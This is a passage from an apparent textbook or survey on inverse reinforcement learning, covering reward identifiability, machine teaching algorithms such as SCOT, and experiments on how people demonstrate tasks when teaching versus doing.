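At λ = 10, the person who prefers coffee to water picks tea 87.9% of the time, coffee 11.9% and water 0.2%. Her neighbour picks water 11.9% of the time and coffee 0.2%. The learner can now tell them apart and measure how strongly each prefers one drink to another. The first person picks tea about 7.4 times as often as coffee. The natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, and dividing by λ gives 0.2, the correct difference in reward.

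This works only if the exponential rule describes her mistakes. Suppose she picks the best drink 90% of the time and picks at random otherwise. She will choose tea 93.3% of the time and coffee and water 3.3% each, even if she prefers one of those two to the other. A learner that applied the exponential rule with λ = 10 would conclude that coffee and water are equally good and that tea is better by 0.33. Skalse and colleagues give the same warning about noisy comparisons, which reveal how strong a preference is under exponential noise but not under many other kinds. They add that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or perfectly Boltzmann-rational, and people's mistakes can also be systematic.

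The learner also has to know λ, since doubling λ has the same effect as doubling every value. It needs a lot of data too if the demonstrator is good. At λ = 50, she would choose coffee only about once in 22,000 choices, so in practice a very skilled expert teaches the learner little more about her second choice than a perfect one does.

Mistakes don't remove the ambiguity from shaping. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a version of the noisily rational demonstrator in an ongoing task. Let π(a|s) be her probability of taking action a in state s, and choose any number v(s) for each state. The reward

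r(s, a) = (1/λ) ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state)

then produces exactly her behaviour, and v(s) is the value of being in state s under that reward. If there are 10 states with 4 actions in each, the learner has to find 40 rewards. The 4 probabilities in each state add up to 1, so her policy supplies only 30 independent numbers. The other 10 are free, one for each state. Cao and colleagues explain that a choice depends on both the immediate reward and the value of where it leads, and her behaviour in one environment doesn't separate them.

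### When the ambiguity costs reward

According to Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity about the reward is harmless if all the rewards that would have produced the same data give the same result in the learner's intended use. This is usually true when the learner plans in the environment where the expert gave the demonstration. In the owner's house, a robot that infers a rug penalty of 5 takes the same detour as one with the correct penalty of 1, and both have zero regret.

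The learner's reward has to make the expert's choice better than its alternatives, not just as good. With a rug penalty of exactly ⅔, both routes earn −6, so the expert's detour and the direct route are both optimal. If the robot picks the direct route, the careful owner loses 1. This is a small exception to Brown and Niekum's statement that a learner loses nothing by planning with any non-constant reward under which the expert's policy is optimal.

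Ambiguity that was harmless in one house can lead a robot to choose the wrong route in another. The owner's true rug penalty and a penalty of 5 both explain everything she did in her old house. Suppose she moves, and the detour now takes 12 steps while the direct route is the same as before. She would cross the rug, since crossing earns −7 and the detour earns −12. A robot that settled on a penalty of 5 calculates −19 for crossing, so it takes the detour and she gets 5 less reward.

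The learner may also misjudge risk. Suppose the robot's reward can depend on how an action turns out. When the owner carries tea across a tiled floor, she spills it 10% of the time. Her reward is −10 for a spill and 0 for a dry crossing, so a crossing averages −1. The robot could also explain her behaviour with −2 for a dry crossing and +8 for a spill, because 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 8 is also −1. In a new house the tiles are more slippery, and half the crossings end in a spill. The true average is now −5, but the robot's estimate is +3. If there is also a carpeted route with a reward of −3, the robot will still take the tiles, leaving her worse off by an average of 2 per trip.

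Skalse and colleagues prove that when the effects of actions change, a reward function can fit the old behaviour perfectly and still give the affected actions any average rewards at all in the new environment. Even knowing the exact long-run value of every action in the old environment would not remove this ambiguity. The theorem requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome, so a simpler reward without that dependence avoids this particular problem.

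Simpler forms also have problems. Suppose the learner attaches rewards to actions, and in the old house the owner turned left for the hall and right for the dining room. With the potentials from the table, the learner's reward for turning left could include the spurious 7, and its reward for walking on from the hall the −10. In a new house with the two rooms swapped, turning left earns the 7 without the −10. The added terms then favour the left turn by 18 points, regardless of what the owner thinks of the dining room.

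If the reward depends only on the state, there is much less room for shaping. Cao and colleagues show that, when actions have deterministic effects, a learner can often recover such a reward up to a constant from one noisily rational demonstrator. Recovery fails if, for example, a hall leads only to a lift that can be entered only from that hall. At γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the hall's reward and subtracting 10 from the lift's doesn't change the demonstrator's behaviour, because anyone who gains 9 in the hall loses 10 one step later, which discounts to 9. The result also assumes that her true reward depends only on the state, and she may well care about how the robot gets somewhere.

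A robot that has to act in a new environment needs a way to deal with all the rewards that still fit the demonstrations. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* addresses this by using centroids, a kind of average, of those rewards. In the drinks example, the average of the two candidates is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which still gives the robot no basis for choosing between coffee and water.

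### Watching the expert in more than one environment

A learner can also find differences between rewards by changing the environment. Amin and Singh consider a learner that can build any environment and then see what a perfect expert would do in every state. The learner first offers the expert pairs of states to choose between, until it has found the best and worst states. Then, for each remaining state, it offers her a choice between that state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst.

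Even a perfect expert will reveal how strong her preferences are if someone gives her the right choices. In the example with three drinks, she values tea at 0.6, coffee at 0.4 and water at 0. The learner offers her coffee or a gamble that gives tea with probability q and water otherwise. She takes the coffee at q = ½, the gamble at ¾, the coffee at ⅝ and the gamble at 11/16. From these choices, the learner can infer that coffee is worth between 0.625 and 0.688 on a scale where water is 0 and tea is 1. The true value is ⅔.

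The method tests all the states at once, so the number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, this works out to about 21 environments. The reward's scale and additive constant stay unknown, but they don't affect what the expert would do in any environment.

Amin and Singh admit that giving a learner this much control is unrealistic. In a more modest version, the learner can only add walls to a 10-by-10 grid in which one square is worth 10, five squares are worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. When the learner saw the expert's policy in only one maze, its largest error on any square averaged more than 5, even with the best of the many combinations of maze and settings they tried. Their alternative is to choose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible.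 They prove that this method needs at most a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy.

Even deliberate teaching leaves the reward ambiguous if it takes place in only one environment. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes this point about the original work on assistance games, which considers a single environment in which the human tries to resolve the robot's uncertainty. The paper suggests combining that approach with several tasks.

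Cao and colleagues prove that two noisily rational demonstrators with the same reward can be enough to identify it up to a constant. The demonstrators must either discount at different rates or act in environments that work differently, and their actions must have sufficiently varied effects. The table of potentials shows why different discount rates help. At γ = 0.9, the additions of 7 and −10 for the hall total 7 − 9 = −2, the same as for the dining room. At γ = 0.5, they total 7 − 5 = 2, while the dining room still gets −2. A less patient person whose true rewards included these additions would therefore favour the hall by an extra 4 points, and the learner can check whether she does. In practice, it may be hard to find two people with identical preferences and different, known degrees of patience.

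The learner has to get those discount factors right. In a toy problem from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), for every pair of discount factors there was a reward that explained both experts' demonstrations, but about 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks.

A deadline can have the same effect with one person. On her last step she has no future to consider, apart from a final reward that Cao and colleagues assume the learner knows, so her choices show how the immediate rewards of the actions in each state compare. Her choices on earlier steps show how the states compare. Suppose an action taken in a given state always has the same result, she can stand still at the start, and she can reach every state within d steps. Then any deadline of d + 1 steps or more is enough to identify the reward up to a constant, provided the reward doesn't change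 over time and the learner sees enough attempts.

Some preferences stay hidden however many experts the learner watches. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows this for preferences about variables that the demonstrator's actions don't affect, such as the weather. If the owner gets an extra reward of 5 on sunny days whatever she does, the total for every route rises by the same amount, so nothing she does with the tea will reveal the bonus.

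The theorems also assume exponential discounting, in which each further step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) reviews the earlier identifiability results, including those of Ng and Russell, Cao and colleagues, and Skalse and colleagues, and finds that all of them make this assumption. A hyperbolic discounter instead discounts a reward steeply for the first delay and less for later ones. Some IRL algorithms allow for this, but the papers that introduced them did not work out which rewards the algorithms can distinguish.

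## Which expert demonstrations teach the most?

A demonstrator can often teach well without doing the task any worse. In the office-supplies game, she had to give up a little reward to inform the robot because she had only one situation to act in. If she can choose where to start, she can act optimally throughout and still pick the most informative demonstrations.

The tea robot's owner usually starts in the kitchen. Her detour from there shows that the rug penalty is at least ⅔, if each step earns −1. Suppose she also carries a cup from the window, where the direct route again takes four steps, three of them on the rug, but the way around takes eight. Crossing earns −7 and going around earns −8, so she crosses, which shows that the rug penalty is at most 4/3. In the new house with the 12-step detour, a robot that had settled on a penalty of 5 took the wrong route, but any penalty between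 ⅔ and 4/3 gives the right one. The robot would have learned nothing about the rug from a walk that started at the hall door, because the shortest route from there doesn't cross it.

### The smallest set that is enough

Brown and Niekum treat this choice as a problem of *machine teaching*. The teacher already knows the answer and looks for the fewest examples that will lead a particular learner to it. Since many rewards always fit the same behaviour, they don't require the learner to find the true weights, only to behave well:

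minimise the number of demonstrations, subject to w\*·(µ(π\*) − µ(π̂)) ≤ ε

Here w\* is the list of true weights, π\* is the expert's policy, and π̂ is the policy the learner plans after running IRL on the demonstrations. The left side of the inequality is the learner's regret, so ε is the most reward the teacher will let the learner lose.

It is much quicker to work out what the learner can infer about the weights from each demonstrated action than to try every possible set of demonstrations. A grid with 81 starting squares and one demonstration from each has 2⁸¹ possible sets, about 2 × 10²⁴, and each would need its own run of IRL.

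Suppose the expert takes action a in state s when she could have taken b. Let µ(s, a) be the discounted feature counts she expects if she takes a and then follows her usual policy. The value of the action is w·µ(s, a), and an expert never picks an action with a lower value than another, so

w·[µ(s, a) − µ(s, b)] ≥ 0

In the tea example, this is the inequality 2w₁ ≥ 3w₂. On a graph of w₁ against w₂, the boundary is a straight line through the origin, and the true weights must lie on one side of it. With more features, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and the permitted side is a *half-space*.

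The *behavioural equivalence class* of a policy is the set of all weights under which the policy is optimal. It is the intersection of the half-spaces implied by every action the expert would take in every state. A few demonstrations give only some of these half-spaces, so the set of weights consistent with them is at least as large as the class. More expert demonstrations in the same environment can't shrink that set beyond the class, so the best set of demonstrations is the smallest one that narrows the weights to the class.

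Brown and Niekum's grid of six cells, which the previous section mentioned, has two rows of three. The expert wants to reach the top left cell, and the cell next to it is grey. Let w₀ be the reward for a white cell and w₁ the reward for the grey one, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. From the top right, the expert could go straight through grey, but she goes down and around through three white cells. This means that

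w₀(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) ≥ w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₀

which simplifies to w₁ ≤ (1 + γ² + γ³)w₀, or w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀. Her route also shows that w₀ is not positive, since otherwise she would keep walking around to collect more reward. These two inequalities define the whole equivalence class, so one demonstration from the top right tells the learner everything that this expert's behaviour in this grid can reveal. Grey must be at least 2.539 times as bad as white.

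If she starts directly below the grey cell, her route shows only that w₁ ≤ w₀. The learner might then conclude that both kinds of cell have a reward of −1 and cut through grey from the top right. If the true rewards are −1 for white and −3 for grey, this route earns −4.51 instead of −4.10, a regret of 0.41.

### Shrinking the space of possible rewards

*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) introduced the first algorithm for choosing such demonstrations. The algorithm limits every weight to a fixed range, so that all the candidate rewards lie in a cube, and draws many random points from the cube. The fraction of points that lie in every half-space so far estimates the learner's remaining uncertainty. At each step, the algorithm adds the demonstration that reduces this fraction the most, and stops when the fraction is small enough.

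The algorithm tended to pick starting points where the expert's options were almost equally good. In one task, a robot had to reach a star by either a long path over easy ground or a short path over ground that used ten times as much energy. The algorithm chose the start at which the extra distance and the extra energy roughly balanced. From any other start, the expert's choice would have been consistent with a wider range of values for that energy use. Across two tasks on this map, the learner needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to learn equally well when the starts were random. On a second map with two goals, it needed about 8 times as many.

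Brown and Niekum found that this method usually stops too early, partly because a small volume of candidate rewards doesn't guarantee a small regret. Some of the remaining candidates may still lead to bad behaviour, so the user has to find a suitable threshold for each environment. If the threshold is too low, the algorithm never finishes.

The volume is also hard to estimate when there are many features. Once the remaining region takes up much less than a millionth of the cube, a million random points will probably all miss it. The estimated uncertainty is then zero, so no further demonstration can reduce it.

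Ties cause a more basic problem. Suppose two actions are equally good in some state and the expert demonstrates both. Each demonstration shows that the chosen action is at least as good as the other, so the weights must lie exactly on the boundary between the two half-spaces. With three features, this boundary is a flat sheet through the cube. The sheet has no volume, so the algorithm calculates that no uncertainty is left, even though the sheet may still contain very different rewards. In one of Brown and Niekum's examples, the algorithm stopped before the expert had shown anything about how red cells compare with grey ones.

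### Covering every constraint

Brown and Niekum's own algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), avoids volumes entirely:

1. It computes the expert's optimal policy from the true weights, along with the expected feature counts of each action.
2. It lists all the half-spaces that define the policy's equivalence class.
3. It deletes the redundant ones. A half-space is redundant if the others already exclude everything it excludes, which a linear program can check.
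4. It generates one or more optimal demonstrations from each possible start and notes which of the remaining half-spaces each one reveals.
5. It picks the demonstration that reveals the most half-spaces, then the one that adds the most new ones, and so on until it has covered them all.

The last step is a standard way to approximately solve *set cover*, the problem of finding the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. SCOT always terminates and never has to run IRL to test a candidate set. The only rewards consistent with its demonstrations are those under which the expert's policy is optimal.

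Brown and Niekum prove that SCOT is a "(1 − 1/e)-approximation" for several common learners, including Bayesian IRL, if the demonstrations contain no errors. Under the standard result they cite, if the smallest complete set has ten demonstrations, SCOT's first ten reveal at least 63% of the half-spaces. This result does not limit how many more demonstrations SCOT needs to reveal the rest. The usual bound on the total number of demonstrations grows with the logarithm of the number of half-spaces.

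They compared the methods on 20 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features, where each demonstration was a single action in a single state:

| Method | Actions shown | Regret | States with a wrong action | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 points | 5.15 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume, 1 million points | 6.65 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 |
| Volume, 10 million points | 8.45 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
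| Random choice | 17.70 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0 |
| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1 |
| SCOT without step 3 | 66.74 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12 |

SCOT clearly beats the volume method, but much of the difference in regret comes from showing about twice as many actions. Random choice, which shows about 17 actions, as SCOT does, also has far lower regret than the volume method. Comparing SCOT with random choice is therefore a fairer test of selection. Choosing demonstrations with SCOT instead of at random reduced the regret from 0.015 to 0.001 and the share of wrong actions from about one in ten to one in 150. The random demonstrations evidently covered most of the decisions that mattered for reward but missed many that mattered less.

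SCOT works in a single environment, so it can't remove ambiguity that only a different environment would reveal. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, extend it to multiple environments with HSCOT. HSCOT lists the half-spaces available across the training environments, picks environments until they cover every half-space on the list, and then picks demonstrations within those environments. It can also pick other feedback, such as corrections.

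The first test of HSCOT used 50 six-by-six grids with the same true reward weights but different layouts, and held out ten for testing. The learner had zero regret on the ten unseen grids after HSCOT's demonstrations, and substantially more after an equal number chosen at random. HSCOT drew its demonstrations from an average of 4.3 grids and the random method from 5.2, so the advantage did not come from showing the learner more grids. In a second test, with lava to avoid, the regret was close to zero. However, the unseen grids were similar in kind to the training grids, and a layout that requires a new kind of choice could still reveal that the learner had inferred the wrong reward.

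### Watching the learner's progress

SCOT chooses all its demonstrations in advance, whereas a driving instructor watches the student and picks the next exercise to fix whatever is going wrong. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study teachers of this kind. Their learner adjusts its weights after each demonstration:

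new weights = old weights + α × (feature counts of the demonstration − feature counts the learner expected from itself)

where α is the size of the adjustment and both counts begin from the same start. If the expert drives over less grass than the learner would have, the weight on grass goes down.

An *omniscient* teacher knows this rule and the learner's current weights. From her optimal demonstrations, she picks the one that will move the weights closest to their target. Suppose each demonstration removes at least a tenth of the remaining distance. Then 22 demonstrations are enough to reduce the distance tenfold, and 44 to reduce it a hundredfold. The number needed grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is now the regret the teacher will accept. The proof assumes she always has a demonstration that moves the weights in nearly the right direction, but some environments don't provide one.

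An earlier workshop paper by Kamalaruban, Mittal and colleagues, *Assisted Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives a bound of order 1/ε² on the number of demonstrations needed when the teacher picks them at random. On that bound, a target ten times as strict takes 100 times as many demonstrations. The paper's bound for an informed teacher is much lower, but the two aren't directly comparable. The random-teaching bound is for how well the learner predicts the expert's actions, while the informed-teacher bound is for the distance between the weights.

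A real teacher can't read the learner's weights, so the 2019 paper adds a *black-box* teacher, who tests the learner from every starting point after each batch of five demonstrations. She then demonstrates from the one where the learner's reward differs most from her own. In a driving simulator, the learner could already avoid cars and stones but still had to learn about grass, pedestrians and a carpool lane. Its weights approached the target much faster with either the omniscient or the black-box teacher than with random demonstrations. On the carpool lane, the black-box teacher did better than the omniscient one because she directly targeted the largest loss of reward.

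This strategy fails if the learner cannot learn what the teacher keeps showing it. In another test, the learner's reward model could not represent a rule about carpool lanes and police. The black-box teacher kept demonstrating the same type of road without progress, and the learner ended up worse overall than with random demonstrations.

The learner can also choose the starting states itself, by asking the expert what she would do in them. Brown and Niekum compared this approach with SCOT on 100 random grids. The best strategy, asking about the state where the learner's current plan risked losing the most reward, performed nearly as well as SCOT. Asking about the state where the learner was least sure which action to take ended up no better than asking at random. A learner that asks good questions can get much of the benefit of a skilled teacher, even if the expert knows nothing about how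 it learns.

### Can people learn to choose better demonstrations?

Before SCOT can choose demonstrations, it needs to know the true reward weights, which features the learner uses, how the environment works, and that the learner will interpret each action as a set of half-spaces. A person who knew all this could specify the weights directly. The algorithms are still useful for finding out how few demonstrations a task requires, and for the reverse problem of a robot that teaches people. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) starts with the robot's known reward weights and uses equivalence classes to measure how well each demonstration conveys them to a person. The method assumes that people learn by something like IRL, which is uncertain.

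A human teacher may be able to use the idea behind the algorithms even if she can't run them. Cakmak and Lopes tested this with 80 people recruited online. Each participant taught one of four navigation tasks to a robot on an imaginary planet. When a participant clicked on a starting square, the program drew the optimal route from there, so participants only had to decide which routes to show. The researchers asked all of them to be informative and offered $4 to the best teacher.

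Of the 40 people given no further advice, only 5 chose an optimal set of demonstrations. The other 40 read a short explanation that told them to show the robot every type of terrain and to start where several routes were reasonable, because a path teaches little if the alternatives are obviously bad. Of these, 17 chose an optimal set. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (calculated p < 0.01 for the four tasks together).

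The advice helped most on the task with costly terrain. Without it, the average participant's demonstration failed to rule out 54% of the candidate rewards. With it, the figure fell to 30%, compared with 0.06% for the best possible demonstration. This was the only task with a statistically significant reduction in the table of results, although the text names a different one. Even with advice, more than half of the participants did not give the best demonstration. Some assumed the longest path would be the most informative, and others started very close to the goal.

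In *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills*, Aoyama and Howard (2021) had 32 participants teach a motorised pendulum to move in a certain way by picking two of its states. The robot then received the correct force for each state. Instead of an explanation, participants were given a score out of 100, which was higher when the two states gave the robot more distinct information. With the score in view, they chose significantly better states than a control group did (p = 0.009), but the drop in the robot's error was not quite significant (p = 0.062). After the score was removed, their choices for the same movement were hardly better than before the training, yet they chose better states for a second movement (p = 0.029). This apparent transfer may be a chance result, since it is hard to see why a skill would transfer to a new task but not last on the old one. The robot also copied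 a controller directly rather than inferring a reward.

In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) trained ten novices to rate a robot arm's actions by showing them the ideal rating next to their own, and compared them with ten who practised without this guidance. On the task the guided group had practised, the error in the arm's path fell by 89%. On a new task their ratings were 64% more accurate, but the 70% drop in the arm's error was not significant (p = 0.27). Sun and colleagues suggest that several policies earned the same reward on the new task, so better ratings did not reliably change the path. The participants were learning to rate actions that somebody else had chosen, which is a different skill from choosing what to demonstrate.

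## Do people teach when they demonstrate, and should the learner count on it?

People change how they do a task when they know somebody will learn from watching, even if they have no training as teachers. *Showing versus Doing* gives the example of cooking a chicken. A cook who only wants dinner works as efficiently as she safely can, but one who is teaching a beginner makes sure he sees her wash her hands after touching the raw meat, so that he learns to keep it away from other food. If the beginner knows she is teaching, he can learn more from what she emphasises. But if he thinks she is teaching when she is only making dinner, he may read meaning into incidental details.

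### Showing a task and doing it

The paper builds its model of a teacher in three steps. It starts with a noisily rational person who is only *doing* the task. It then works out what an observer who expects such a person would conclude from each trajectory j. This gives P_observing(R | j), the observer's probability for the reward R. Finally, a person who is *showing* the task prefers the trajectories that would convince this observer:

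P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)^α

At α = 0 she picks at random. The larger α is, the more reliably she picks the clearest trajectory.

The tea robot's owner could follow this rule. With λ = 1, the detour raises an observer's probability that she is careful from 50% to 86%, and crossing the rug lowers it to 23%. If she is careful and teaches with α = 2, she takes the detour with probability 0.86² / (0.86² + 0.23²), or 93%, up from 73% when she is just fetching tea. By the same calculation, an indifferent owner who teaches crosses the rug 97% of the time, up from 88%, so teaching makes the two owners easier to tell apart.

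*Showing versus Doing* first tested the model with 59 people recruited online, who moved around a grid with three possible goals. In one type of trial, going right and then up was as short as going up and then right, but going right first also looked like the start of a walk to a different goal. One group earned a bonus for reaching the correct goals. The other, the teaching group, earned a bonus based on how well a partner who did not know where the goal was did after seeing their moves. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, the teaching group took the clearer route in 1.82 out of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for the other group (p < 0.001). The teaching group also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted.

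The second experiment in the same paper is closer to teaching a reward function. The analysis covered 58 of the 60 people recruited. Each participant crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a yellow goal worth 10 points. White tiles were worth nothing. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), giving 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. Participants first practised working out each of the eight for themselves, so they knew what a learner would have to find out.

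The experimenters then told everybody which colours were safe and split them into two groups. In the doing group, a participant earned 2 cents for each point she won. In the showing group, she earned this too, but she also expected to earn the points that another person would win on a new grid after watching her. (In the end, the experimenters paid every teacher as if this partner had done as well as possible.) The groups behaved differently on three measures, all with p < 0.01:

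| Measure | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of time on coloured tiles after first reaching one | 82% | 87% |
| Number of returns to a square already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

A teacher who wanted to show that orange and purple tiles were safe would walk over both, stay on them when she could have used white ones, and sometimes go back and forth between them.

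The teachers did not give up any points to do this. The two groups won about the same total (p = 0.80) because, as a reviewer of the *Showing versus Doing* draft noticed, a long route over safe tiles earns exactly as much as a short one. So the experiment shows that people choose clearer demonstrations when doing so takes only a little extra time, but not that they would accept a lower reward on the task, which Theorem 3 on assistance games sometimes requires.

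Another reviewer asked whether the teachers were simply behaving more randomly. In the published paper, the teaching model fitted the showing group's behavior better than an ordinary planning model did, even though the planning model could be set to any level of randomness.

The paper also tested the demonstrations on a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that people are just doing the task. The algorithm inferred more accurate weights from the showing group than from the doing group. The paper shows this gain in a chart but gives no number in the text. The direction matters more than the size here, because teaching helped even a learner that does not account for it.

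### Planning what the observer will believe

The 2016 model ranks trajectories only by how clear they are, so it can't describe a person who weighs clarity against points. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, give the teacher a reward that combines the two:

reward for a step = points for the step + κ × (observer's new probability for the true reward − observer's old probability)

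κ sets how much the teacher cares about being understood. If later rewards count as much as early ones, the changes in probability add up to the total rise over the whole demonstration. Suppose κ is 10 and the observer starts by giving each of the eight reward functions a probability of 1/8. A route that raises the probability of the true one to 5/8 is then worth 5 points to the teacher. She would step on two dangerous tiles and lose 4 points to take that route, but she would not step on three.

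To plan this way, she has to keep track of the observer's beliefs as well as her own position. This explains the looping, because a second visit to an orange tile achieves nothing on the grid but can make the observer more confident that orange is safe. When Ho and colleagues fitted the new model to the 2016 data, it explained the showing group's behavior significantly better than a model without teaching for seven of the eight reward functions, compared with only one for the doing group.

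Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, tested whether people would also teach when it meant giving up points. Their 80 new demonstrators had to reach a goal worth 50 points, and they lost 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile. Green "jumper" tiles carried the player over the next tile with a probability of ¾ if the jumpers were strong and ¼ if they were weak. Teachers won 50 points if a partner could tell whether the jumpers were strong or weak, and lost 50 if the partner couldn't.

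A teacher with strong jumpers can try to jump over a red tile, but the attempt fails a quarter of the time and loses her 2.5 points on average. Since the partner's answer makes a difference of 100 points, the risk is worth taking if it raises the partner's chance of being right by more than 2.5 percentage points (arithmetic). The attempt signals a strong jumper only if the partner thinks about her intentions and realises that nobody would aim at a red tile with a weak one. Teachers jumped more often than people who were just playing, and a larger share of their jumps were risky (p < 0.0001 for both). This is better evidence than the coloured tiles that people will give up points to teach, although they were teaching how the world works, not what they wanted.

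To test what human observers learned, the researchers also showed each of the 464 demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. They told half of these observers that the demonstrator knew they were watching and was trying to show them the answer. The demonstrator's intention made more difference than the observer's expectation. The odds of a correct answer were 1.5 times as high if the demonstrator had been teaching, and 1.14 times as high if the observer expected to be taught. Observers who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would improve to about 86% in the first case and 82% in the second.

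Telling observers to expect teaching did not help them significantly more with demonstrations from actual teachers than with other demonstrations. If they had been carefully interpreting a teacher's choices, the instruction should have helped with teachers' demonstrations and misled them about the others. It may instead have made them pay closer attention. In the jumper experiment, the same kind of instruction had no detectable effect on the accuracy of 320 observers (p = 0.90), while demonstrations by teachers more than doubled the odds of a correct answer. Ho and colleagues suggest that the observers' interpretation could add little more because they only had to choose between two possibilities.

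An observer's expectations can matter more in other settings. Ho and colleagues apply their model to a 2013 experiment by Király, Csibra and Gergely, in which infants watched an adult switch on a light with her head while her hands were either free or holding a blanket. When she first got the infant's attention and called the infant by name, infants copied the head movement more if her hands had been free. When she did not address them, there was no detectable difference. In the model, an infant who expects to be taught can infer that an adult with free hands chose to use her head for a reason.

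### Learners that expect a teacher

A pragmatic learner adds one more step to the model of showing and doing. It assumes the demonstrator chooses trajectories to convince a literal learner, and it uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward under that assumption.

If the tea robot is pragmatic and assumes α = 2, it expects a careful owner to take the detour 93% of the time and an indifferent owner to take it 3% of the time. After one detour, it assigns a 97% probability to the owner being careful, compared with 86% for a literal robot. If a careful owner is in a hurry and walks across the rug instead, the literal robot's probability that she is careful drops to 23%, and the pragmatic robot's to 7%. The pragmatic robot draws a stronger conclusion in both cases, which helps if the owner is teaching but does damage if she isn't.

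In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* and in the cooking example from Malik and colleagues, the robot interprets people in this way.

Brown and Niekum build a pragmatic learner of a different kind, Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL). It looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations both optimal and informative. Ordinary Bayesian IRL treats each demonstration as a separate sample of the expert's behaviour, so a set of three near-identical demonstrations is no stranger to it than a varied set. A teacher would avoid repeating herself. BIO-IRL takes this into account by multiplying the usual likelihood by

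exp(−c × information gap)

The number c sets how confident the learner is that the demonstrator is teaching. At c = 0, BIO-IRL is the same as Bayesian IRL.

The learner computes the information gap for each candidate reward. It assumes the candidate is correct and runs SCOT, the set-cover algorithm from the same paper, to find what a good teacher would have shown. It keeps only as many of SCOT's demonstrations as it has actually seen, then compares how closely SCOT's demonstrations and the observed ones each narrow the possible rewards down to those that give the candidate's optimal policy. If a teacher with that reward could have shown something much more informative, the gap is large and the learner lowers the candidate's probability.

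In one example, the states form a row and are coloured orange, white or black. The learner sees one short demonstration that fits several policies. Bayesian IRL assigns these policies equal probability. BIO-IRL assigns more probability to the policy of someone who likes orange and black equally and prefers both to white. A teacher who liked black best would have started at the far left and walked all the way to the right, so BIO-IRL treats the absence of that walk as evidence against that preference.

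Brown and Niekum also tested BIO-IRL on a task in which a ball has to go into one of four bins. Across 50 randomly drawn rewards, BIO-IRL learned more efficiently than Bayesian IRL from the same demonstrations. But the SCOT algorithm had generated those demonstrations, so the learner's assumption about its teacher was exactly right. The test therefore can't show how well BIO-IRL would learn from a human teacher.

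### Which wrong assumption does more damage?

A designer often won't know whether people are teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which assumption is safer. Their answer uses four players:

- H₀ is a person who is just doing the task.
- R₀ is the literal learner, which responds as well as possible to H₀.
- H₁ is a person who is teaching R₀.
- R₁ is the pragmatic learner, which responds as well as possible to H₁.

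U(H, R) is the payoff that the two players share. It could be the reward that the robot earns for the person or the accuracy of its inference. Milli and Dragan prove that in every game of this kind

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so R₀ can't do better with that person.
2. H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, because that is what it means for her to teach R₀.
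3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ can't do better with that person.

A literal learner with a teacher therefore always does at least as well as a pragmatic learner with someone who isn't teaching. The proof assumes only that the teacher does no worse than if she had ignored the learner, so she need not teach perfectly. The second inequality would fail if her attempts to teach confused the literal learner.

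Milli and Dragan illustrate the problem with a robot that has to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a person who is just walking somewhere takes the grass half of the time and the pavement the other half, while a person who is teaching always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement. If the robot starts with a 50% probability that grass is allowed and then sees someone on the pavement, a literal robot, which assumes the person is just walking, lowers that probability to one third. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, lowers it to zero, and is wrong whenever grass is allowed and the person just happened to take the pavement.

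To compare the four pairs, let the payoff be 1 minus the square of the probability that the robot gives to the wrong answer. Under this score, a robot does best by using its honest probabilities. The block-building task from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives another comparison. There, 25% of people want shape A, and the payoff is 1 for the right shape and 0 for the wrong one. Both columns are arithmetic:

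| Person | Learner | Grass | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Pragmatic | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Teaching | Literal | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Just doing the task | Literal | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Just doing the task | Pragmatic | 0.75 | 0.63 |

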